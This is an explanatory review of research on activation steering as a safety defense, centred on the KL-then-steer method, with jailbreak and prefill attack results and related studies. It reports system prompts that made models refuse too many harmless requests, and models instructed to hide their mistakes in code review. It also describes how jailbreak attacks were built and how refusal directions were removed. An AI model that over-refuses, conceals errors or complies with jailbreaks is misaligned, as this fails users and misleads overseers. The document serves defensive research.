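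The paper doesn't give the value of c, the maximum strength in training, so a reader can't tell whether the strengths the researchers later used, such as −0.5 and −0.75 against jailbreaks, fall within the range used to train the copy. Knowing c would not fully settle this, because the size of a push also depends on the vector's length, and a vector from sentences about crime may be longer or shorter than one from refusals.

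### Unsteered minibatches and the choice of concepts

Two settings are meant to limit how far the model drifts from the original when it isn't being steered. One is that 12.5% of minibatches get no vector, so the objective compares the unsteered copy with the original. Stickland and colleagues suggest that without these minibatches the model would become too specialised in being steered.

The other setting is the range of training concepts. The narrow version includes only concepts whose vectors made the original model give harmful answers in initial tests, while the broad version includes every concept. The researchers expected the narrow version to do less damage to the model's general abilities because it targets fewer behaviours.

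They trained a model with each combination and measured its quality on MT-Bench without steering. The original model scored 6.53.

| Training concepts | Minibatches without steering | Off-state MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 12.5% | 6.63 |
| Narrow | 0% | 6.44 |
| Broad | 12.5% | 6.49 |
| Broad | 0% | 6.44 |

When all minibatches were steered, narrow and broad concepts gave the same score. Leaving some minibatches unsteered raised the score by 0.19 with narrow concepts and by 0.05 with broad ones. Stickland and colleagues used the highest-scoring combination, narrow concepts with 12.5% unsteered minibatches, for all their other experiments.

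These results are weak evidence for either setting. The copy is not trained to outperform the original, so the best model's lead of 0.10 is probably noise, and noise of that size could account for most of the other differences too. Choosing the best of four noisy scores also tends to make the chosen model look slightly better than it is. The differences may be small because even the models with 0% unsteered minibatches were sometimes steered very weakly. With k drawn evenly between −c and c, a tenth of minibatches have a strength below a tenth of the maximum, which is close to no steering.

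The ablation also tests the models only with steering turned off, so it doesn't show which combination best preserves quality while a vector is active, or which keeps steering most effective on harmful requests. A defender who mainly steers flagged requests might prefer a different combination from one who wants the unsteered model to stay unchanged.

### Other ways to match the original model

Stickland and colleagues also tried training the copy on the original model's outputs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In initial experiments this was less effective than the KL loss, though they give no figures. One likely reason is that a written answer contains less information than a distribution. If the original is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "You", a sampled answer contains only one of them, and training on that answer lowers the probability of the other. The KL loss uses the full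 distribution at every position.

They also briefly tested a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a model more likely to produce responses with high rewards. It gave similar results but was about ten times slower, which would stretch the 12-hour run to about five days, so they dropped it. They still think reinforcement learning is worth exploring, because a reward model could ideally avoid penalising helpful effects of steering, whereas the KL loss penalises every change to the original model's predictions, including improvements.

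### What the training never sees

The training requests are almost all benign and include none of the attacks that Stickland and colleagues later used to test the model. Some of those attacks combined harmful requests with ten jailbreak formats, five from a website that collects them and five from earlier research. In others, the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's answer. The researchers held out the jailbreaks to imitate a developer who meets a new kind of attack after release.

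The copy also doesn't train on the steering vectors that operators later use. The training vectors come from sentences about concepts such as crime and tennis. The harmlessness vector comes from pairs of answers to harmful requests. The vector against sycophancy comes from 40 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that follows the user's suggestion and one that is correct. The researchers used the same trained copy with both vectors. A model that tolerates vectors from the training concepts could still react badly to a vector that points in a very different direction, and the paper doesn't report how similar the training and deployment vectors are.

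The researchers used information about harmful behaviour when they designed the training, because the narrow set includes a concept only if steering with it had already made the original model give harmful answers. A developer who expects a different kind of problem might not know which concepts to include. The broad set avoids this selection, but the researchers set it aside because its off-state score was slightly lower.

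The objective does not reward a model for responding to steering as intended, and a model that met it perfectly would be unaffected by steering vectors. Steering still reduced jailbreaks after training, which Stickland and colleagues attribute to the difference between jailbreak prompts and the ordinary questions in the training data.

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that trains directly for the wanted effect. It replaces the feed-forward network at one layer with a trainable substitute and freezes the rest of the model. The objective is an equally weighted sum of three losses: one rewards the target behaviour under steering, another keeps the steered model's answers to harmful requests close to the original's, and the last keeps unsteered answers close to the original's. Every update therefore includes unsteered answers, whereas KTS uses them in one minibatch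 in eight. *STR* also puts the original model first in the KL divergence, so the loss mainly penalises the steered model for giving low probability to text the original would produce. As in KTS, the steering vector used in training differs from the one operators use afterwards. But *STR* needs examples of the target behaviour and of the harmful requests to protect against, while KTS needs only ordinary conversations and sentences about a set of concepts.

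## How well did KL-then-steer work?

KTS recovered most of the quality that Llama-2-chat-7b lost when steered with a moderate harmlessness vector, and about a quarter of what it lost with a strong one. But the moderate vector barely reduced the success of attacks, and a short run of ordinary safety training protected the model better at the same quality.

### The tests and their judges

For the jailbreak test, Stickland and colleagues listed 14 kinds of unwanted behaviour, from helping with crimes to claiming to have internet access, and used language models to write 20 to 40 requests for each. They put the requests about illegal activity, race and nationality into ten jailbreak formats, and added the plain requests from all 14 categories. GPT-3.5-turbo graded each answer from 1 to 4, and they counted a 3 or 4 as a successful attack.

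The grading instructions describe a chatbot for a family-friendly company. An answer that claims a capability the model lacks can get a score of 3, so the attack success rate (ASR) mixes minor lapses with serious ones. The instructions also tell the judge to treat nonsensical text as harmless. A vector strong enough to garble the model's answers would look like a good defence, so the ASR is only informative alongside a quality score.

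The prefill attack used 50 harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model without safety training, wrote the first 50 tokens of an answer to each, and the model under test continued from there. GPT-4-turbo rated how fully the result complied with the request, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. This attack succeeded 92% of the time against the original model, compared with 20.3% in the jailbreak test.

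Stickland and colleagues measured quality with MT-Bench, and say that losing one point on it can be roughly equivalent to halving the computing power used in pretraining. They tested sycophancy with TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and added a randomly chosen suggestion from the user, such as "I think the best option is (A)".

The paper gives no error bars, but the test sizes allow rough estimates. Each request in the prefill test changes the rate by 2 percentage points, and a rate of 74% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The jailbreak test has roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts, so a rate of 20% has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. If grades on individual MT-Bench questions typically differ from the average by 2.5 points, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

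### Results at the same steering strength

The table compares the original model with the KTS model when both receive the same harmlessness vector.

| Steering strength | Jailbreak ASR, original → KTS | Prefill ASR, original → KTS | MT-Bench, original → KTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% → 20.4% | 92% → 90% | 6.53 → 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 19.3% → 17.7% | 86% → 88% | 6.05 → 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 17.6% → 17.6% | 74% → 74% | 4.67 → 5.17 |

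At k = −0.5, steering lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points. The steered KTS model scored only 0.10 below the unsteered original, so KTS removed 79% of the loss. At k = −0.75, the original lost 1.86 points and the KTS model scored 1.36 below the unsteered original, so KTS removed 27% of the loss. These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit because the KTS model's unsteered score was 0.10 higher than the original's. Measured from its own unsteered score, the KTS model lost 0.20 points at k = −0.5 and 1.46 at k = −0.75, so KTS removed 58% and 22% of the loss.

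KTS therefore helped most at k = −0.5, where steering had the least effect. At that strength, steering made the KTS model resist one more prefill attack out of 50 and lowered its jailbreak ASR by 2.7 points. At k = −0.75, steering made it resist eight more prefill attacks, but the model was still much worse at ordinary questions. Its jailbreak ASR was about the same at both strengths.

An operator who can choose any steering strength might prefer to compare the models at the same ASR. On the jailbreak test, the KTS model reached 17.7% at k = −0.5, while the original needed k = −0.75 to reach 17.6%. Their MT-Bench scores at those settings were 6.43 and 4.67, so by this measure KTS removed about 95% of the loss from steering. This is the best result for KTS in the paper, but it depends on a difference of 1.6 points between the two models' jailbreak ASRs at k = −0.5, which could be noise. The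 prefill attack doesn't support it, because both models needed k = −0.75 to get down to 74%, where KTS scored only half a point higher on MT-Bench.

### Steering the same model against sycophancy

Stickland and colleagues then steered the same KTS model, without further training, with a vector against sycophancy.

| Steering strength | Picks the user's suggestion, original → KTS | Correct answers, original → KTS | MT-Bench, original → KTS |
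|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% → 68% | 28% → 28% | 6.53 → 6.63 |
| −1 | 41% → 35% | 37% → 41% | 6.45 → 6.61 |
| −1.5 | 28% → 22% | 33% → 39% | 6.13 → 6.24 |

Training against side effects did not make steering less effective. At k = −1, sycophancy fell by 33 points in the KTS model and 30 in the original. Steering also raised the KTS model's accuracy when the user made no suggestion, from 38% to 44% at k = −1, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% for the original.

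KTS improved accuracy on the questions, but MT-Bench provides less support for it here because this vector did little damage. At k = −1.5, the KTS model scored 0.11 higher than the original, almost the same as its lead without steering, so the training seems to have prevented no loss of quality at that strength.

Stickland and colleagues also tried a system prompt telling the model to use its own judgment instead of blindly following the user. The prompt alone reduced sycophancy only to 56%. Adding the vector at k = −1 reduced it to 18%, but only 32% of answers were correct. The KTS model at k = −1.5 had similar sycophancy (22%) and got 39% of answers right. A model can avoid the user's suggestion by choosing another wrong answer, so accuracy matters as much as sycophancy.

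### Checking the headline claims

Stickland and colleagues claim in their abstract that their best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks while staying almost as helpful as the original model. Elsewhere they attribute the 44% to KTS combined with DPO, their fine-tuning baseline. None of the KTS results in their tables matches that figure. A 44% reduction from the original ASR of 20.3% would give about 11.4%. The two steered combinations of KTS and DPO reached 13.5% and 10.6%, reductions of 33% and 48%. The closest match is a system prompt with no steering, which reduced the ASR to 11.6% and the MT-Bench score to 3.54.

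The introduction reports that KL-then-steer (KTS) prevented 44% of successful jailbreaks with a loss of only 1.5% on MT-Bench. KTS at k = −0.5 lost 1.5% but prevented only 13%. The combinations that prevented 33% and 48% lost 3.5% and 6.6%. No model in the tables has both of the claimed figures.

The paper also claims a 45% reduction in sycophancy, which is too low. Going from 68% to 35% is a 49% reduction, and going from 68% to 22% is a 68% reduction. The paper may mean the second drop in percentage points, which would be 46.

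### Safety training and system prompts

The next table compares KTS with the alternatives that Stickland and colleagues tested. The DPO models used the same harmlessness data as the steering vector, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. To combine DPO with KTS, the researchers added both sets of trained weights to the original model without further training.

| Model | k | Jailbreak ASR | Prefill ASR | MT-Bench |
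|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| KTS and DPO, rank 128 | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |
| DPO, rank 1 | 0 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |
| DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 |
| KTS and DPO, rank 1 | −0.125 | 10.6% | 72% | 6.10 |
| System prompt: suspicious request | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
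| System prompt: suspicious user | 0 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |

DPO at rank 128 had the same MT-Bench score as KTS at k = −0.5 and did better against both attacks. It also trained much faster. These results favour DPO for a developer who already knows which behaviour to prevent and has examples of it. KTS makes more sense when the developer expects to need new vectors later.

Adding KTS to DPO helped a little. At rank 128 and k = −0.125, it raised the MT-Bench score from 6.17 to 6.30 with almost no change in jailbreak ASR. At rank 1, it raised the score by 0.09 but also raised the jailbreak ASR from 7.7% to 10.6%. Stronger steering did not reduce the ASR of the DPO models any further, perhaps because the vector came from the data those models had already been trained on. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful alongside fine-tuning but does not replace it.

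No combination brought the attack success rate near zero. The lowest jailbreak rate, 7.7%, came from a model without KTS, and the prefill attack succeeded at least 72% of the time with every combination. The researchers say their method is not appropriate where avoiding failure is crucial.

The two system prompts did badly on MT-Bench because the models refused too many harmless requests, unsurprisingly, since the prompts told them that every request or every user looked suspicious. More careful prompts might have done better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods for making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a given concept in their answers. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept. The researchers scored the intended effect from 0 to 2 and averaged eleven side effects, including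 losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than this baseline without larger side effects. One of the best steering methods, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points in the larger model, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

Yang and colleagues did not test KTS, which might have narrowed the gap. It is also easier to prompt a model to express a concept than to resist an attack, where the user's text works against the prompt.

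### Steering only flagged requests

Stickland and colleagues designed KTS for a system that classifies each request and steers only the suspicious ones. They tried two classifiers. The first was a logistic probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at layer 20. It labelled 80% of the MT-Bench questions safe and 67% of the jailbreak test unsafe. The second was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model about the same size as the model it protects. It labelled all of the MT-Bench questions safe and 70% of the jailbreak test unsafe. All results below use k = −0.5.

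| Model | Requests steered | Jailbreak ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| Original | flagged by probe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original | flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| KTS | all | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KTS | flagged by probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| KTS | flagged by Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Stickland and colleagues call the original model with Llama Guard 2 comparable to KTS with steering always on. Its quality was slightly better, because the classifier flagged none of the benchmark questions and the model answered them all without steering. But it was hardly safer than having no defence, with an ASR of 20.0% compared with 20.3%. Always steering the KTS model reduced its ASR by 2.7 points, while steering only on prompts that Llama Guard 2 flagged reduced it by 1.2. If that difference isn't noise, more than half of the benefit of always steering came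 from prompts that the classifier had labelled safe.

The benefit of KTS in such a system is clearer with the probe, which wrongly flagged a fifth of the MT-Bench questions. Steering on those questions lowered the original model's score by 0.10 points and the KTS model's by 0.04. KTS therefore reduced the harm from false alarms, although these differences are also well within the noise. The probe's results on MT-Bench may be optimistic because the researchers chose its layer partly by its accuracy on those same questions. The probe also runs at layer 20, while the researchers add the steering vector at layers 2 to 22, so a working system would have to process flagged prompts a second time or start steering later.

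Other studies also find that much of the damage comes from steering inputs that didn't need it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that vectors with a positive effect overall still harmed performance on a large part of the data, including examples where the model already behaved as intended. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering on every input ruined a model's performance on logical entailment, but applying the vector only to the contradiction problems it was meant for removed the side effects on that benchmark. That experiment assumed the operator knows each problem's type, whereas a classifier has to predict it and can be wrong.

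### Steering only some tokens

A gate can also control steering token by token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave the models system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and steered them towards honesty.

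Their methods measure how far each token's activation lies along the steering direction and compare the result with a boundary that separates honest from dishonest answers. Tokens on the honest side are left alone. Suppose the boundary is at 2, and three tokens lie at −1, 1.9 and 3:

- Uniform steering adds the same amount to each, say 4, which moves them to 3, 5.9 and 7.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target, say 6. The tokens end up at 6, 6 and 3.
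- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP), at its basic strength, reflects tokens below the boundary to the other side. The tokens end up at 5, 2.1 and 3.

On Llama, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 and kept the text coherent. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, including MT-Bench. StMP preserved general ability best. StTP did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty, where activations from ordinary questions lay near or below the boundary. StTP moved those activations all the way to the target, while StMP barely moved the ones near the boundary, like the token at 1.9 above. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, and 50% would be a tie. Answers from the model steered with StMP won about 42% of comparisons, and those from the other two methods won about 9% each.

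Unlike KTS, selective steering needs no fine-tuning, so it can't cause drift when steering is off. But it depends on ordinary text lying on the right side of the boundary, or at least close to it, and the failure of StTP on Llama shows that this isn't guaranteed. KTS doesn't require this. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same model or combined them, though there is no obvious obstacle to steering a KTS model selectively.

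### Newer models and other languages

Stickland and colleagues tested KTS only on Llama-2-chat-7b, a model from 2023, and there seems to be no published replication on a newer one. Results for uniform steering on Llama-3.3-70B show that the problem KTS addresses still exists. But a larger model may have more room to learn to tolerate a vector, or may react to it differently, so KTS would have to be tested on one to find out.

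MT-Bench is in English, so it doesn't test how well KTS works in other languages. Yang and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model the same kind of instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering mostly kept its intended effect outside English, but its side effects often grew. Difference-of-means vectors, the type used in KTS, reduced answers' relevance to the question by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, on a scale from 0 to 2. They reduced fluency by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Prompting reduced relevance by 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and barely affected fluency. If KTS mainly protects the kind of text it trains on, a developer with users in several languages would need to train and test it in each of them.

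## Why can steering still work after its effects are penalised?

The steering vectors Stickland and colleagues applied after KTS training still reduced both jailbreaks and sycophancy, even though steering would not affect a model that fully minimised the KTS loss on every possible request.

### The out-of-distribution explanation

Stickland and colleagues attribute steering's continued effect to the training data. On their account, the model learns to counteract the vector on the general questions and conversations it trains on, but this correction does not carry over to jailbreak prompts because they are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

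They give this as the reason but do not test it directly. Their evidence is that a given vector changes the target behaviour about as much after KTS as before, with the table comparing each model to its own unsteered score.

| What changes | Vector and strength | Change in original model | Change in KTS model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill attack success | harmlessness, −0.75 | −18 points | −16 points |
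| Jailbreak attack success | harmlessness, −0.75 | −2.7 points | −2.8 points |
| Picking the user's suggestion | anti-sycophancy, −1.5 | −43 points | −46 points |
| MT-Bench score | harmlessness, −0.5 | −0.48 | −0.20 |
| MT-Bench score | harmlessness, −0.75 | −1.86 | −1.46 |
| MT-Bench score | anti-sycophancy, −1.5 | −0.40 | −0.39 |

Steering with the harmlessness vector reduced attacks by similar amounts in both models, but the KTS model lost less quality. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if training had only slightly weakened the vector everywhere. At k = −0.75, most of the quality loss remained, so training had not cancelled much of the vector even on ordinary questions.

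KTS did not reduce the quality loss caused by the anti-sycophancy vector, so the vector's continued effect on sycophancy is weak evidence about the difference between ordinary and unusual prompts. The vector may have been as unfamiliar to the model as a jailbreak prompt.

A direct test would measure the KL divergence that one vector causes on new ordinary conversations and on jailbreaks, before and after KTS. If Stickland and colleagues are right, training should shrink the divergence much more on the ordinary conversations than on the jailbreaks. They don't report this comparison.

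### A toy model of learned cancellation

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and let z be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. The probability of refusing is then 1/(1 + exp(−z)). After KTS training, steering changes z by

Δz = k (w·v)(1 − g(x))

Each entry of w is the rate at which z changes with the matching entry of the activation, and w·v is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and v. The function g(x) is the share of the push that the trained model cancels on prompt x. Before training, g is 0 on every prompt. On prompts where g is 1, steering has no effect.

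Let v be (2, −1, 0), the vector from the earlier example, and let w be (1, −2, 5). Then w·v = 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, so steering with k = 0.5 raises z by 2 if the model cancels none of the steering. Suppose z starts at −4 on the question about freezing bread, so the model refuses 1.8% of the time. Steering raises this to 11.9%. On a jailbreak where z starts at −1, steering raises the refusal rate from 27% to 73%.

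KTS reduces the harm to the bread question. For small pushes, its loss on an ordinary prompt is about

½ p(1 − p) k² (w·v)² (1 − g(x))²

where p is the original probability of refusing. This is smallest when g is 1. Jailbreaks are not in the training data, so no term in the loss depends on the value of g for a jailbreak.

That doesn't mean g stays at 0 on jailbreaks. The same weights process every prompt, so learning to cancel the vector on one prompt can change what happens on another. A simple way to represent this is

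g(x) = a + b·f(x)

The number a is the cancellation that applies to every prompt. The function f(x) measures how strongly the model detects some feature of ordinary conversation, and b is how much the cancellation depends on that feature. Suppose f equals F on all ordinary prompts and 0 on jailbreaks, so that g equals a on jailbreaks.

Training starts with a and b at 0 and continues until g is 1 on ordinary prompts. Gradient descent changes b by F times as much as a at every update, so training ends at a = 1/(1 + F²) and b = F/(1 + F²).

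| F, the feature's value on ordinary prompts | g on the bread question | g on the jailbreak | Steered refusal rate on the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.9 | 31% |

All three trained models have zero loss, and their steered refusal rate on the bread question is back at 1.8%, so a developer who measured only clean-distribution drift couldn't tell them apart. But steering protects the model with F = 3 almost as well as it did before training, and barely protects the model with F = 1/3. Stickland and colleagues' explanation is, in effect, that real models resemble the one with F = 3. This is plausible, since a language model detects many features that separate ordinary questions from jailbreaks, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

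In practice, training also stops well short of g = 1. If lost quality were proportional to drift, the MT-Bench losses in the first table would imply a g on ordinary questions of about 0.35 at k = −0.5 and 0.11 at k = −0.75. These estimates are rough because MT-Bench is noisy and a real model's cancellation also depends on the vector and its strength. Steering may survive KTS partly because KTS cancels little of the vector anywhere. If so, longer or more intensive training might reduce the side effects further but also weaken the steering.

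For a backdoored model, the loss leaves the value of g on triggered prompts just as open.

### When models do resist steering

Other research supports the toy model's prediction that a model learns to withstand an intervention on the kinds of prompts it trains on. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while an intervention suppressed refusal by removing the part of each activation along the refusal direction, at randomly chosen layers and token positions. In some training examples, the answer began with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, and the model had to refuse from there.

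The method reduced attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, including attacks that manipulate the refusal direction itself. Here, the training data included the harmful prompts on which the models had to withstand the intervention. The models may have learned another way to produce refusals instead of cancelling the change, but either way an operator would have the same difficulty suppressing refusal by steering.

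Even a small share of such data may be enough. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W′ = W − a·dd′W

where d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the fraction of it to remove. On harmful prompts, this lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The average refusal rate rose back to 61%.

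The share of the steering effect that survives fine-tuning is the drop in refusals that remains afterwards, divided by the original drop. For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 96% before steering, 1% after steering and 51% after fine-tuning, so 45 points of the original 95-point drop remained, or 47%. The average over the five models was 31%. But fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the steering edit had removed from the weights, so the models had mostly learned to refuse in some other way.

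Ninety-eight percent of the effect survived reinforcement learning on a different dataset. Glass and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the training methods, since the datasets and settings also differed. They think the amount that survives depends on how strongly the training data opposes the steered behaviour. Their results for brevity only partly fit this explanation. Few OpenOrca examples oppose short answers, and a brevity vector kept its full effect in the three Llama models after fine-tuning on that data. But it lost about 70% of its effect in Qwen3-14B and all of it in SOLAR-10.7B.

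Unlike in KTS, the edit in these experiments was permanent and every weight could change. But if 0.1% of the 200,000 KTS training conversations resembled the attacks that an operator later wanted to steer against, the model could learn from those 200 examples to ignore the vector during such attacks. A developer using KTS should therefore check the supposedly benign data for prompts that resemble attacks.

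Exposing a model to steering during training does not necessarily make it resistant. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, and none of the models reported a vector on unsteered prompts. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training.

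One reason is that strong steering garbled the original models' text. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent. The trained model remained fluent but often gave the wrong answers that the vector encouraged. KTS could make steering more effective in the same way, by keeping the model coherent while a vector changes its answers.

This training made the models worse even without steering. Although half of the training examples were ordinary instructions, Qwen2.5-32B went from complying with 1% of harmful requests to 23%, and Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The training rewarded correct reports and good answers but had no loss to keep the model close to the original. KTS has one, which probably helps explain why it changes the unsteered model much less.

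The models' ability to detect steering also depended on the vector. Gemma-2-9B detected 64% to 96% of vectors when their cosine similarity to the type used in training was about 0.7 or higher, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. This somewhat supports the earlier concern that a KTS model might not tolerate vectors unlike those it was trained on. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that models would need training to give correct outputs despite the added vector in order to resist steering. KTS does this only on ordinary requests, where an operator wants resistance.

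Some resistance to steering appears without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered simple questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. The vector remained active throughout. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of its steered responses, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the larger model's rate to 14.8%.

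Larger models might therefore sometimes undo steering that an operator wants, though the researchers tested only vectors for irrelevant topics, not safety-related ones. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, after which it tried to correct itself more often but succeeded in the same share of attempts. KTS steers the model during training, which the researchers did not do but suggest as a next step.

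Their experiments also bear on the earlier concern that KTS trains only on finished text. Steered continuations from Llama-3.3-70B scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when they had no earlier text to build on, and 30.4 with the same vector when the researchers put relevant text before them. In KTS training, the preceding text is always relevant, which may hide some of the drift.

Training unrelated to steering can also change how well steering works. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages of training. In the branch trained to follow instructions, the steering success score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 in the final model. In the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference training, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. These scores come from one steering method and one model family, but they are another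 reason to measure steering again after fine-tuning.

### Supervised Transcoder Replacement

The KTS loss does not determine what a vector does outside the training data. Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR), Yu and colleagues' method, determines this for a chosen behaviour by rewarding that behaviour during training.

The transcoder is the trainable substitute for one of the model's feed-forward networks. It has many more internal features than the network it replaces, most of them inactive at any time, and computes

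z = φ(xW_enc + b_enc), y = zW_dec + b_dec

where x is the activation entering the feed-forward network, y is the output that replaces the original network's output, and z lists the transcoder's features. The function φ sets most of the features to zero. In an ordinary activation, a single number can contribute to many unrelated behaviours, so pushing on it disturbs all of them. Yu and colleagues hope that a wider, sparser list separates these behaviours. Their transcoders have 65,536 features in the Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama, and steering can change only 256 of them.

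Suppose a transcoder has four features with values (0, 3, 0, 1), and steering adds 2 to the first and subtracts 2 from the last. The result is (2, 3, 0, −1) in the Llama version, which allows negative values, and (2, 3, 0, 0) in the Gemma version, which replaces them with zero.

In the first stage, the researchers train the transcoder together with an auxiliary steering vector u, which pushes the features during training. They compute the three losses as follows:

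- The target loss, with u active, rewards corrigibility, a preference for accepting correction or modification. Each question has two possible answers, and the loss is −ln U, where U is the share of probability that the model gives to the corrigible answer, averaged over both orders of the answers. If the shares are 0.75 in one order and 0.65 in the other, U is 0.70 and the loss is 0.36.
- The protection loss is the KL divergence between the original model without steering and the new model with u active, on harmful requests from a collection called SALAD-Bench.
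- The off-state loss is the same divergence with no steering, averaged over corrigibility questions, harmful requests and general text.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the transcoder, discard u and fit a new vector with an existing steering method. Because the protection is in the model, the method doesn't need a protection objective of its own.

In the toy model, the target loss keeps g low on corrigibility questions, and the protection loss pushes it towards 1 on harmful requests. But no loss covers ordinary requests while steering is active, so g could take any value on the question about bread. KTS constrains steering on ordinary requests but not on harmful ones, while STR does roughly the opposite. Yu and colleagues tested corrigibility and harmful compliance, but not the quality of ordinary answers. Someone could add steered ordinary conversations to the protection data,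 though this might weaken the steering effect.

The researchers tested STR with three ways of fitting the vector: Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a supervised steering vector (SSV) optimised only for the target behaviour, and OPIUM, which is also designed to limit side effects. The table shows corrigibility on 716 new questions and attack success on 1,073 harmful requests from three benchmarks not used in training. Values are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

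| Model | Vector | Corrigibility, original → STR | Attack success, original → STR | Difference in attack success (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 77.1 → 78.5 | 11.4 → 10.9 | not reported |
| Gemma-3-4B | CAA | 80.3 → 79.5 | 45.9 → 14.5 | −31.4 (−35.8 to −26.9) |
| Gemma-3-4B | SSV | 79.7 → 79.6 | 42.5 → 14.4 | −28.0 (−31.9 to −24.2) |
| Gemma-3-4B | OPIUM | 80.7 → 79.4 | 38.9 → 13.8 | −25.0 (−28.7 to −21.5) |
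| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 76.7 → 79.3 | 17.2 → 16.3 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAA | 83.2 → 82.2 | 25.8 → 14.4 | −11.4 (−14.3 to −8.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SSV | 74.1 → 84.7 | 20.4 → 15.4 | −5.0 (−7.2 to −2.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 80.8 → 80.2 | 17.4 → 16.5 | −0.9 (−2.8 to +1.0) |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | 73.2 → 78.2 | 10.9 → 11.1 | not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | CAA | 81.5 → 84.1 | 32.8 → 12.3 | −20.5 (−24.2 to −16.9) |
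| Gemma-3-12B | SSV | 82.0 → 84.1 | 35.0 → 12.9 | −22.1 (−25.5 to −18.8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | OPIUM | 81.4 → 84.1 | 26.3 → 12.4 | −14.0 (−17.0 to −11.1) |

STR removed most of the safety loss that steering caused in the Gemma models. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, CAA quadrupled the original model's attack success rate but raised the STR model's only from 10.9% to 14.5%. The protection also held on harmful requests from new sources, though none of them used jailbreaks. Most of the remaining successful attacks came from HarmBench, where the rate for CAA in Gemma-3-4B was 29.6%, compared with 1.8% and 3.0% on the other two benchmarks.

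The gains were less clear in Llama, where steering had done less damage. STR made no clear difference to attack success with OPIUM, whose objective had already kept the rate close to the unsteered level. Corrigibility was lower in the STR model than in the original model, by 0.9 points with CAA (confidence interval 0.3 to 1.5) and 0.6 points with OPIUM. In Gemma-3-4B, none of the three corrigibility differences was clearly nonzero. The clearest gain was with SSV in Llama, where steering reduced corrigibility in the original model but increased it in the STR model.

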